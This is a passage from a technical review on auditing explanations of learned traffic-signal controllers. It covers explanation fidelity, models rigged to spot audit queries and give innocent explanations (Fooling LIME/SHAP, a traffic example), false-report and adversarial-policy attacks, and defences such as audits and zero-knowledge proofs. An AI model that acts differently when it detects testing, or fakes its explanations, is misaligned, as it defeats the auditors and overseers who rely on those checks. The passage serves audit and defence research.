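Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the maximum is over actions. If this ceiling were 65%, a graph scoring 63.4% would be almost as good as possible, and most of its errors would come from the policy's randomness. If it were 95%, most of the errors would come from the graph, and redrawing it with more nodes would show how many were due to grouping. When the policy is under attack, the graph's predictions should be compared with the action the policy would have taken, not the one the attacker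 forced. The published figures include none of these measurements, so they can't show whether the explanation or the policy was responsible for the errors.

The experiment also differs from strategic use in two ways. First, the attacker overrides the agent's actions. At a junction, this would mean seizing control of the lights rather than sending them a false report, as a strategic user might. Second, the attacked agent seems to have had its own graph, fitted to the attacked episodes. An engineer who had already published an explanation would want to know how the old graph performs on new behaviour, and it might well do worse than 42.8%.

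Low fidelity doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is easy to attack. AdvExRL was the safest of the agents under attack, but the graph predicted its actions correctly only about a third of the time. The researchers don't give an attack rate for the protected agents' fidelity scores, but all three are below both scores for the unprotected agent.

### What people understood from the graphs

Shefin and colleagues also recruited 270 people and divided them into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three explanations (the risk and reward numbers alone, a CAPS graph, or the combined xSRL graph) for one of the three protected agents. Participants watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

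For unprotected agents under attack, participants answered 48.14% of the questions correctly with the numbers alone and 60.37% with either graph. For protected agents, the figures were 68.88% with the numbers, 73.7% with the CAPS graph and 77.4% with the xSRL graph. The extra numbers in xSRL therefore made no difference for unprotected agents and a small difference at best for protected ones. The comparison for protected agents is uncertain, because the paper's separate results for the three protected agents average about 64.5% for the CAPS graph, not 73.7%.

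Participants also had to choose the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. Averaged over the three types of protection, 70% chose correctly with the numbers alone, 84% with the CAPS graph and 81% with the xSRL graph. For AdvExRL, 83% chose correctly with the CAPS graph and 70% with the xSRL graph, but in groups of 30 this is a difference of four people.

People did fairly well with graphs that predicted only about a third of the protected agents' actions. A graph can be wrong about most of an agent's individual moves and still show that it usually reaches the goal, and Shefin and colleagues suggest that participants used the outcomes in the graphs to pick the safer agent. Participants had also already seen the attack succeed on video. The study shows that people can recognise a known weakness with the help of a graph, but it didn't test whether they could find a new one.

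### Faithful to the model, wrong about the task

Even a surrogate with high fidelity can be a poor guide to the task the model was built for. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with neural networks that predict numbers. He fitted a linear formula g to each network f and measured how well the formula reproduced the network's predictions:

λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

A λ of 1 means that the formula reproduces the network perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the network's average prediction. For medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92. Eshbaugh also compared the models' predictions with the actual costs, using a score (R²) on which 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.87, a linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, and the linear copy of the network scored only 0.67. The copy matched the network's predictions closely but missed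 what made the network more accurate than a simple formula.

He also tested what happens when the data change. He trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then tested it on the lowest and highest tenths as well. In the lowest tenth, λ dropped from about 0.65 to 0.289. In the highest tenth, λ stayed at about 0.65, but the copy, which had been much less accurate than the network, became more accurate, with a typical error of 0.841 compared with the network's 0.927.

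The fall in the lowest tenth shows that a surrogate can lose fidelity because its inputs change, though the result for the highest tenth shows that this doesn't always happen. These networks only predict prices, and nobody was changing the inputs for gain, so the size of the fall is little guide to what would happen with traffic signals. But the results show why an average over ordinary cases can't replace a test on the group of interest.

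Whether a surrogate's poor accuracy on the task matters depends on what the surrogate is for. An engineer who wants to know what the installed controller will do needs a surrogate that reproduces the controller's mistakes. A surrogate that "corrects" a weakness in the controller would hide that weakness from the engineer.

### How researchers report fidelity now

ReShap shows current practice and some of its problems. Qian and colleagues ran learned policies for 1,000 episodes each in the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner and in LunarLander, where the player must land a spacecraft gently. They recorded every state and action, then trained decision trees and two kinds of regression model as surrogates that copy the policies. They describe the surrogates as consistent with the policies because all the training states come from the policies' own play. Training on these states is a good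 choice for explaining ordinary play, but it leaves out any state that another player might deliberately create.

In Ms. Pac-Man, one policy took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The resulting tree has a single leaf and matches the policy every time. Qian and colleagues rightly call this match trivial. A traffic signal that was almost always green for the main road would raise the same problem. A surrogate that always predicted "main road" would have very high fidelity but would not show when the side road gets a green light.

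For one LunarLander policy, the decision tree matched 78.0% of the actions but earned only 45.6% of the policy's reward when it flew the lander itself. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, matched 73.0% of the actions but earned 198.4% of the reward. Ross and colleagues warned that small errors can build up. This happened to a linear regression of a different policy, which crashed the lander and earned −258% of that policy's reward.

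Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure of a surrogate and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the policy. But if it is meant to explain a policy that stays in control, fidelity should be the main measure, since a surrogate that earns almost twice the reward describes a different, better policy. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, had already criticised earlier methods for increasing reward while ignoring consistency with the original agent. They added a measure of fidelity to the feedback that trains the surrogate.

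Published fidelity scores can also describe a fuller explanation than the one people read. ReShap prints its trees only to a depth of three, to keep them legible, but reports fidelity and reward for the full trees. Its user study with 50 people also measured whether they could work out the tree's action, not the original policy's, so a person could answer every question correctly and still be misled about the policy wherever the tree is wrong. Anyone who publishes a shortened explanation should measure the fidelity of the shortened version.

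When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a surrogate rarely matches the policy exactly. *ORCAID* (2026), which explains such policies with sets of rules, instead reports the mean squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the policy's on test data, along with the ratio of their rewards. This average can hide a serious error in a single state, which may be the only one that matters to a strategic user. For example, a surrogate that is off by 0.1 in each of 100 states has the same mean squared error as one that is right in 99 states and off by 1 in the last.

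### Testing on three sets of states

A test of fidelity under strategic use needs three sets of states, with a separate result for each. The first comes from recordings of ordinary use that were kept out of the surrogate's training data. It provides a baseline by showing how well the surrogate matches the policy under ordinary use.

The second set comes from simulated users who have learned to gain more from the policy. At a junction, the experimenter would let simulated drivers practise false reports and changes in timing, and record everything the controller receives. The experimenter would then count how often the policy and the surrogate choose the same action in the recorded states. Including several kinds of driver is better than including only the most successful one, because real drivers will differ in skill and in what they want. If some of these states are added to the surrogate's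 training data, the test should use different simulated drivers.

The third set contains rare states in which a wrong prediction could have serious consequences, such as a queue about to block a level crossing. Ordinary recordings may contain few or none of these states, so the experimenter may have to create them in the simulator. Candidates can be found with a method from McCalmon and colleagues. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, they mark a state as critical when the highest and lowest estimated rewards of the available actions are far apart.

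The three results shouldn't be combined into one average. Suppose a test has 950 ordinary states with 98% fidelity and 50 strategic ones with 60%. The combined figure is 96.1%, which is high despite the poor fidelity in strategic states because the test contains so few of them. Small sets also give less precise estimates. A measured fidelity of 60% has a margin of error of about five percentage points with 400 independent states, but about 14 points with 50.

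Within each set, disagreements should also count according to what is at stake. If w(s) is the gap in reward between the best and worst action in state s, weighted fidelity is

F_w = 1 − Σ w(s) 1{π̂(s) ≠ π(s)} / Σ w(s)

Suppose the wrong light adds 10 seconds of total delay in 95 test states and 300 seconds in the other five. A surrogate that is wrong in four of those five and right everywhere else has an ordinary fidelity of 96%. If each state is weighted by its delay, the total weight is 95 × 10 + 5 × 300 = 2,450 and the errors account for 1,200 of it, so weighted fidelity is only 51%. The policy's own reward estimates could easily supply the weights, but they may be wrong in the unfamiliar states that strategic users create. Restarting the simulator from each state, trying each action and measuring the delay is safer.

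Users also have a stake in what the controller does. With four cars waiting on each approach and 30 seconds of green for each, total delay is the same whichever approach goes first, so a disagreement there has a weight of zero. But every driver on A waits 30 seconds less if A goes first, and a single false report would be enough to break the tie. A second calculation that weights each state by what a user could gain there would count this disagreement.

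If fidelity is low on the strategic states, the engineer can use the ceiling F_max to decide what to do next. When the ceiling is high, the policy is predictable but the surrogate doesn't capture some of its behavior, so the engineer can add strategic states to the surrogate's training data or make the surrogate more detailed. When the ceiling is low, the policy's actions vary, and a better explanation would give the probability of each action instead of naming just one.

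## Checking that the explanation has not been manipulated

Tests of fidelity assume that a policy responds to a tester's queries as it would to real traffic, and that whoever supplied the explanation derived it honestly from the policy that runs the lights. But an operator, such as a company that runs a city's signals, may supply a flattering explanation to win approval for a policy that drivers can exploit. A user may also alter the policy's inputs to change its explanation without changing its actions, which would mislead the engineer. Most of the evidence about dishonest operators comes from classifiers that assess loan applicants or defendants one at a time, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to a controller.

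### Answering test queries differently

SHAP and a similar method called LIME explain a single decision by altering the input and recording how the output changes. LIME takes a case x, makes many altered copies x′, and records the decision f(x′) that the model gives for each. It then fits a simple linear formula g by minimising

Σ w(x, x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

Here w gives more weight to copies close to x, and Ω penalizes complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. SHAP can be written in the same form, with w and Ω chosen on game-theoretic grounds.

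Many of the altered copies could never occur. LIME can make them by adding random noise to every number, so at a junction it might record the controller's response to 3.7 cars. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner could take advantage of this. They built a classifier from a biased rule f, which judged people by race or gender alone, a harmless rule ψ, and a detector trained to tell real records from altered ones:

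e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real people are judged by f, while LIME and SHAP mostly record the behaviour of ψ.

The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. When ψ used a single harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every defendant and community tested and for 91% of the loan applicants. The manipulation was somewhat less effective against SHAP, which no longer ranked the sensitive feature first for all the communities, 84% of the defendants and 85% of the loan applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, still counts this kind of manipulation among the most significant findings in its field.

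The disguise has weaknesses that an auditor can use. The classifiers built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real test records, because the detector misclassified some real records as altered. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so it helps to use a method the operator did not prepare for. Most importantly, both methods correctly ranked race first when the detector could not tell real records from altered ones, so realistic queries make this kind of deception much harder.

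The same trick could work on a controller. Suppose a traffic signal follows the car counts that drivers report by radio, but its operator has told the city that it relies on detectors in the road. The operator could program the signal to use the detectors only when it receives a fractional count, which would indicate a test. LIME would then attribute the signal's decisions to the detectors. A driver who falsely reports four cars sends a whole number, so the signal would still follow the report, and the explanation would hide the weakness that the driver exploits. The blurred screens that Atrey and colleagues criticised are unnatural in a similar way, and could be just as easy to recognise.

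In traffic control, unlike in loan applications, a dishonest operator could also detect an audit from the sequence of inputs. Each real traffic state follows from the one before, so a controller with a memory could recognise an isolated query even if all its numbers were realistic. An auditor can reduce this risk by replaying a continuous recording of traffic and changing one car's report partway through.

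### A plausible false reason for each user

An operator can also mislead people who see only their own decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as white shoes. An online service could do the same automatically. Its owner computes the real decision, then creates a second model that ignores the hidden feature but gives this user the same decision, and explains that model instead. Such models are easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore the hidden feature agree with any given decision. The person refused by the bouncer really is wearing white shoes, so they cannot detect the lie from a single explanation.

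If someone is refused entry for wearing white shoes, but someone else in white shoes gets in, comparing their explanations can reveal that the stated reason is false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an *incoherent pair* if they match on every feature that the model's owner admits to using but receive different decisions. They prove that every model using a hidden feature has at least one such pair, though finding it may take an exhaustive search.

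To test how hard the search is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data and treated employment, age, foreign status, and sex and personal status as the hidden features. They took 50 profiles that the networks had not been trained on and gave each one the hidden features of the other 49 in turn. On average, 4.25% of these swaps changed the decision, which counts as a conflict. Swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27% of cases. At 4.25%, checking about 106 independent pairs would give a 99% chance of finding at least one conflict, though Le Merrer and Trédan give 160. At 0.27%, it would take about 1,700 pairs. The owner could also block anyone who sends that many queries.

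Drivers at a junction can check an explanation more easily than loan applicants can, because each change of the lights is a single decision that affects all of them. If drivers on approach A are told that B had the longer queue, the drivers on B can say whether that was true. But conflicting decisions are weaker evidence against a controller than against a classifier. A policy that gives green to A 60% of the time in some state will act differently on two visits to that state 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if nobody is lying. The controller may also be responding to something that happened a minute earlier. An auditor should therefore repeat each case with the same recent history and compare how often each action occurs.

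Differences between explanations are even weaker evidence of manipulation. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that the methods of the time did poorly at giving similar explanations for similar inputs, even when no one was trying to deceive.

### Altering what a controller receives

In *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested manipulation directly on control policies, using agents that play Atari games. In one attack, the attacker knows the agent's network but cannot change it, and instead alters a small patch of the screen image before it reaches the agent. The attacker prepares one faint pattern to use on many frames. The pattern is meant to change the agent's action and keep the saliency map from highlighting the patch, while keeping the final score close to normal.

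To protect the score, the attacker picks moments when the choice of action hardly matters. Huai and colleagues measure this by the variance of the estimated rewards Q(s, a) across the n available actions:

Var = Σ (Q(s, a) − Q̄)² / (n − 1)

where Q̄ is the average estimate. If a traffic signal's estimates for its two options are −10 and −11, the variance is 0.5. If they are −10 and −40, it is 450. Attacking the 10% of steps with the lowest variance barely changed the scores in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, whereas attacking the 10% with the highest variance lowered them severely.

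The evidence that the attack misled the saliency maps is weaker. Huai and colleagues show only one example, from Pong, in which the agent moves up instead of down and the map does not highlight the altered corner.

Near-ties also help a strategic driver, because an engineer who monitors only total delay would not notice a false report that breaks a tie. Keeping the false report from showing up in a saliency map as well would be much harder. The attacker in the Atari experiments knew the network's weights and could adjust individual pixels, while a driver who can only report a whole number of cars has far fewer options.

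In the other attack, someone tampers with the network itself, for example before a developer downloads it. Huai and colleagues continued training an agent with an added penalty on the pixels that its original saliency map had ranked highest. The agent scored about as well as before, but in Pong only about 10% of the 706 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 706. Two random selections of 706 from the input's 7,056 pixels (84 × 84) would also overlap by about 10%, so the new map agreed with the old one no better than chance.

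Some of that change might have come from further training alone, which can move the bright areas of a map. Huai and colleagues do not report a comparison with an agent trained for equally long without the penalty. The agent may also take different actions in some states even though its total score is similar.

A user might also try to change only the explanation and leave the policy's actions alone, which neither attack quite does. Research on classifiers suggests this is possible. Slack and colleagues note that Ghorbani and colleagues found that small changes to an input could greatly alter some explanations without changing the prediction.

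Later tests on control policies come close to this case but do not settle it. *ARB4WM* (2026) computed saliency maps for four agents on a simulated reaching task and found that attacks could shift the maps while the image looked almost unchanged. But the attacks were designed to disrupt the agents, so the maps may have correctly shown a change in how the agents used the image. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) added random noise to irrelevant parts of a robot's camera image, and the maps from its own method barely changed, with a similarity of 0.995 out of 1. An attacker would choose the noise deliberately, so this result is only weak evidence that the maps would withstand an attack.

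### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor could avoid artificial queries altogether by collecting real decisions and their explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many such cases this would take. They treat each explanation as a simple rule g together with a region R around the case, in which the rule is supposed to hold. The rule's error is the share of real cases in that region for which it gives the wrong decision:

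L = Pr(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R)

The auditor wants to know how often this error exceeds an acceptable level, but can measure it only with other cases from the same region. If a random case has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the smallest region, a sample of 10,000 cases will contain 0.01 cases from that region on average. The auditor would then have nothing to check the rule against, even if the operator had made it up.

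Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an audit needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, any auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some classifier and some set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds once the sample is large enough, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

The region an explanation covers tends to shrink quickly as the number of measurements, d, grows. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of all cases, which is less than one in a billion with 20 measurements.

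These results apply to classifiers with two possible answers and independently drawn cases, and they do not cover SHAP. Successive states at a junction resemble one another, so 10,000 consecutive decisions contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. However, a signal that receives only two counts, each from zero to ten, has 121 possible inputs, and ordinary traffic would produce the common ones many times a day. A signal that uses camera images would be far harder to audit this way.

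The limit also applies only to auditors who cannot choose their cases. A city that can query its controller can create as many cases as it needs in a region, or produce its own explanations. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes an exact search method for explaining policies with discrete states. Starting from one state, the search finds the connected states in which the policy takes the same action, and the smallest changes to the state that would alter it. This avoids the errors of a surrogate and needs only the policy's responses. But the search may include states that real traffic cannot produce, which a dishonest operator could recognise as tests. The auditor should check the important states in a replay of realistic traffic.

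The auditor also has to confirm that the explained policy is the one that runs the lights. If the city has a copy of the policy, it can feed recorded inputs into the copy and compare the results with what the lights did. If the copy and the installed policy differ in 1% of decisions, 300 independent comparisons have about a 95% chance of showing at least one difference. If the policy chooses at random, the auditor also needs a record of the random numbers it used. Without that record, the auditor can only compare how often each decision occurs.

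### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

Operators may refuse to hand over a copy because the model is a trade secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a way around this with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes a check of eligibility for a benefit in which the citizen's income stays confidential. In ExpProof, the secret is the model's weights, and the statement is that LIME really produced this explanation from those weights. It works as follows:

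1. The owner publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and commits to a secret random number.
2. The customer submits a case along with another random number. The two numbers together determine LIME's altered copies, so the owner cannot pick convenient ones.
3. The owner returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

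For LIME's linear formula, the proof shows only that the owner's solution is close to the best possible one, which takes less computation than finding the solution again.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on classifiers for income and credit data, including small neural networks with two layers of 16 units. With 300 altered copies per explanation, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. Another version first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains that case instead. It took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the corresponding ordinary version.

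At those speeds, a busy controller could not prove every explanation as it went along. A signal that makes a decision every five seconds makes 17,280 a day. At 1.17 minutes each, the proofs would take about 337 hours of computing, enough to keep 14 servers running all day, and a larger network would take longer. An auditor could instead pick 100 decisions at random from the day's log, and proving those explanations would take about two hours on one server. The operator would have to commit to the log before learning which decisions the auditor had picked.

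A valid proof does not show that the lights followed the committed network's outputs, so the auditor has to compare those outputs with the recorded lights. The proof also does not rule out a deceptive network. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could train a model to produce innocent-looking explanations while making biased decisions, and that ruling this out would require a proof of how the owner trained it.

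The two-rule classifiers of Slack and colleagues could go undetected for the same reason. The owner could commit to both rules and the detector as a single model, and a correct run of LIME would still produce the harmless explanation. ExpProof makes the model's architecture public, which might expose a separate detector, but a single network trained to behave the same way could look ordinary. At a junction, the auditor would still have to insert a false report into a replay of normal traffic and see whether the lights respond.

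## Testing the policy with simulated users who seek their own gain

An auditor who inserts a false report into recorded traffic has to guess which false report a driver would choose. The recording also can't show how much time the false report saves, because the recorded cars move as they did that day no matter what the lights do. An auditor can solve both problems by running the controller in a traffic simulator and training simulated drivers to shorten their own waits. The drivers learn by trial and error which behaviour works, and the auditor measures how much time they save and how much everyone else loses.

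### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy so that it stops learning.
2. Write down what users can see, what they can do or report, and what each action costs them.
3. Train a simulated user to get the best outcome for themselves against the frozen policy.
4. Run the trained user and an honest user through the same fresh traffic. Compare the user's outcome, other people's outcomes and the operator's objective, such as total delay.

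Freezing the policy makes the training much easier. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a game for two players becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem once one player's policy is fixed. Let T(s, a, b) give the next state when the user does a and the controller does b. The user then faces

T_user(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b chosen by the policy π in state s

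Once frozen, the controller is part of the user's surroundings, like the layout of the road. The user can learn by watching how the lights respond, without seeing the network's weights. Freezing the controller is realistic because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then leave it unchanged. A city that retrained its signals every month would have to repeat the test each time.

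The second step largely determines how to interpret the result. The colluding drivers simulated by Qu and colleagues could see the time, their next junction, the number of cars in each lane approaching it, and how many of those cars were colluding. They lost nothing by making a false report, and Qu and colleagues leave what a cheater might lose to future work. That loss can decide whether a lie is worthwhile. Suppose a lie saves a driver 20 seconds, the city catches one liar in 50, and the penalty is as bad as losing an hour. The expected loss is 3,600 / 50 = 72 seconds, so a self-interested driver stays honest. If the city catches only one in 500, the expected loss drops to 7.2 seconds and the driver gains by lying.

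### Best response and exploitability

The behaviour that gains a user the most against a fixed policy is called the *best response*. *Exploitability* is how much the best response gains over a stated baseline. For a public controller, the obvious baseline is honest behaviour:

E(π) = max U(β, π) − U(honest, π)

U is the user's expected outcome after costs, and the maximum is over every behaviour β that the second step allows.

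Research on games uses other baselines, so published figures for exploitability are not always comparable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures from the value of the game, which is what a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. *ApproxED* (2023) measures from the current score, defining exploitability as how much players can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs.

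Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. The opponent's best response is to play paper every time, which earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. The value of the game is zero, so this is a gain of 0.25 over that baseline. But an opponent who currently always plays scissors earns −0.25 and would gain 0.5 by switching to paper. Measuring from current scores gives the same total as measuring from the value of the game if both players' possible gains are added together, because their current scores cancel out. The choice of baseline still matters when only one side's gain is of interest, as at a junction.

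Some researchers report the exploiter's raw score. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and let one exploiter play against six copies of a policy. The strongest exploiters won 48% of the time, whereas seven equal players would each average a seventh of the score, about 14%.

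The value of the game is a poor baseline for traffic because drivers and the city are not opponents. Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, partly because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task like driving. For example, a signal that minimises delay when every car reports honestly should respond to a longer queue, and a driver can exploit that response.

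### Gains and losses at one junction

In the earlier example of a signal with three cars on A and five on B, one driver on A gets the green by claiming to be four cars. If each green lasts 20 seconds, the lie cuts the total delay for drivers on A by 60 car-seconds and adds 100 for those on B, so overall delay rises by 40 car-seconds.

The driver who lied gets only 20 of the 60 seconds saved, and the other 40 go to two honest drivers in the same queue. A test should therefore report the individual's gain as well as the group's. A city that measured only total delay would see a loss of 40 car-seconds and might underestimate how attractive the lie is to a driver.

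The gain also depends on what other drivers do. Suppose one driver on each approach now claims to be ten cars. The counts are 2 + 10 = 12 on A and 4 + 10 = 14 on B, so B goes first again and the driver on A gains nothing. The lie was a best response to honest drivers on B, but those drivers may not stay honest. The auditor should therefore run the test with several numbers of strategic drivers.

### Thirty colluding cars in Monaco

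Qu and colleagues simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco, with 30 signalised junctions. They picked 30 vehicles at random to collude, each of which could report itself at each decision as any number of vehicles from zero to ten. The signals ran a learned controller called MA2C, in which neighbouring junctions exchange information. The colluding cars trained for a million steps, or about 3,000 simulated runs, and were rewarded for shortening the group's average wait. The researchers compared them with cars that followed simple rules and averaged the results over five random selections of colluders.

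| What the colluding cars report | Their average wait (seconds) | Other cars' average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle each (honest) | 15.33 | 25.31 |
| Always five | 4.60 | 34.51 |
| A random number from zero to ten | 3.11 | 34.69 |
| Always ten | 1.95 | 37.59 |
| Whatever they learned to report | 1.15 | 40.93 |

Training cut the colluders' average wait by 14.18 seconds. Always reporting ten cut it by 13.38 seconds, or 94% as much. For that, the drivers only needed to know that the lights favour larger reported numbers. They could learn this from any accurate explanation of such a controller, and many could guess it. More detailed knowledge of the policy could have saved them at most another 1.95 seconds each, since a wait can't be less than zero.

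The 30 colluders saved about 425 seconds in total, but the other 463 drivers lost about 7,230, or 17 seconds for every second saved. Across all vehicles, the average wait rose from 24.7 to 38.5 seconds. The colluders gained in all five selections, while the effect on the other drivers varied. Their average wait rose to between 35 and 52 seconds in four selections but fell from 25.3 to 22.0 in the fifth.

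Simple rules did worse when the researchers limited how many vehicles a car could report. In tests with one selection of colluders, honest cars waited 14.83 seconds on average. Under a limit of two, cars that always reported two vehicles waited 15.07 seconds and so gained nothing, while trained cars cut their wait to 10.37 seconds by choosing when to exaggerate. Under a limit of three, cars following the rule waited 9.53 seconds and trained cars waited 6.07. A cap on reports therefore reduces the gain from lying but makes knowledge of the policy more useful to those who still lie.

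Qu and colleagues also conclude that collusion works less well as the group grows. The average saving in travel time fell from 19.0 seconds with five colluders to 13.9 with thirty. But the larger group had less waiting to avoid. When honest, its cars waited 14.83 seconds on average, compared with 20 in the smaller group. After training, both groups waited about one second. The figures are therefore weak evidence that competition between colluders would limit the problem.

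### A test on a real junction layout

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) gave their attacker much less information in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*. They simulated a junction in Cologne using traffic measured there. The attacker controls the reported queue lengths for one approach but can only exaggerate them. It can see which lights are green but nothing else about the other approaches. The attacker trains a copy of the controller from these observations and uses it to choose false reports.

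The average wait across the network rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds when the attacker could invent up to ten vehicles in each of two lanes, and to 27.2 seconds with up to twenty. The attacker's copy of the controller agreed with it on only 79% of decisions. A copy trained on all four approaches agreed on 99%, but its attacks were about as damaging, with average waits within 1.5 seconds of those above. An attacker with the controller's actual weights also did no better under the same limits on reports. Exaggerating the queue as much as possible at every step required no copy and raised the average wait to 17.5 seconds with ten vehicles per lane and 28.4 with twenty.

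The attacker's own approach gained very little. With ten invented vehicles per lane, its average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. Few drivers would risk a penalty to save half a second, so a policy can be very vulnerable to sabotage and still give selfish drivers little reason to cheat. The colluders in Monaco had much more to gain, because they waited 15 seconds when they reported honestly.

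The lie that helped the attacker most was different from the one that did the most damage to the network. Saleh and colleagues describe random exaggeration as a failed attack because it raised the average wait across the network to only 9.8 seconds. But it cut the wait on the attacker's own approach to 1.1 seconds, compared with 2.1 for constant maximum exaggeration. A search that rewards disruption could easily miss the behaviour a selfish driver would prefer, so the simulated users have to be trained to seek what real users want.

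A signal with fixed timings, which can't be fooled by false reports because it ignores all reports, gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds at this junction. The learned controller kept the average wait shorter than that even with twenty invented vehicles per lane. Removing the learned controller because it can be exploited could therefore make the average driver worse off, although the attack is still not acceptable to drivers on the other approaches.

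### Defences against false reports

Qu and colleagues suggest stricter certificates for vehicles, automatic detection of unusual reports, training methods that make the controller more robust, and frequent updates to the policy. Updates would help against drivers who need months of practice, but not against drivers who report ten every time. Saleh and colleagues repeated their attack on five controllers trained separately in the same way. The attack affected all five and roughly doubled the average wait, from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. A new policy that relies on the same reports is likely to have the same weakness.

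A more direct defence is to detect the invented vehicles. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) describes a way to find false vehicle identities in the messages that cars broadcast. One of the attacks in its benchmark simulates congestion to mislead neighbouring vehicles. A traffic signal could use a similar check, although misleading a car's route planning differs somewhat from getting a green light.

Saleh and colleagues propose checking reports against physical limits, such as how fast a queue can grow, but have not yet tested this. They rightly say that any such defence should be tested against an attacker who adapts to it. For example, if the signal rejects any reported queue that grows by more than two cars in ten seconds, a driver could add two invented cars every ten seconds on the way to the junction. A test that replayed the old false reports would show the defence working perfectly. To find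 out whether it works, the auditor has to add the new limit to the second step and retrain the simulated drivers.

### Opponents that win by being seen

Users can also exploit a policy without giving it false data. Gleave and colleagues studied this with simulated humanoid robots in games where each robot sees the other's position. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time-steps. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time-steps, rewarding the blocker only for the final result. A policy trained this way, to beat one fixed opponent through ordinary moves, is called an *adversarial policy*.

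The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The new blocker never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing only the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. Against the normal blocker, however, hiding the opponent raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78% of games. Seeing the blocker therefore helped the runner in ordinary play but hurt it badly against the adversary. A saliency map that marked the blocker's position as important would be correct in both cases, but a reader couldn't tell from it which effect to expect.

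The researchers also tested whether any unfamiliar opponent could beat the policy. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone was rarely enough. But in a penalty shoot-out between the same kind of robots, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games in some cases. These comparisons are easy to run, and they distinguish a policy that fails in any unusual situation from one that fails only when someone has searched for a situation that defeats it.

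An engineer can run the same hiding test on a traffic signal. After training the strategic drivers, the engineer replaces A's reported count with a typical value and runs the traffic again. If the drivers' advantage disappears, they were gaining through the reported count. If it remains, they may have learned something else, such as arriving when the signal tends to favour their approach. As with the runner, the signal will probably serve honest traffic less well without the count, and the engineer can measure that loss in the same test.

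Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by training it against the adversarial blocker. That blocker's win rate dropped to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal one. Training against both blockers worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, somewhat more than before the repair. New adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the first one had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which suggests that the repair had removed the original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness. After repairing a policy, testers therefore need to search for new attacks as well as check that the old one no longer works.

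### People outside the task

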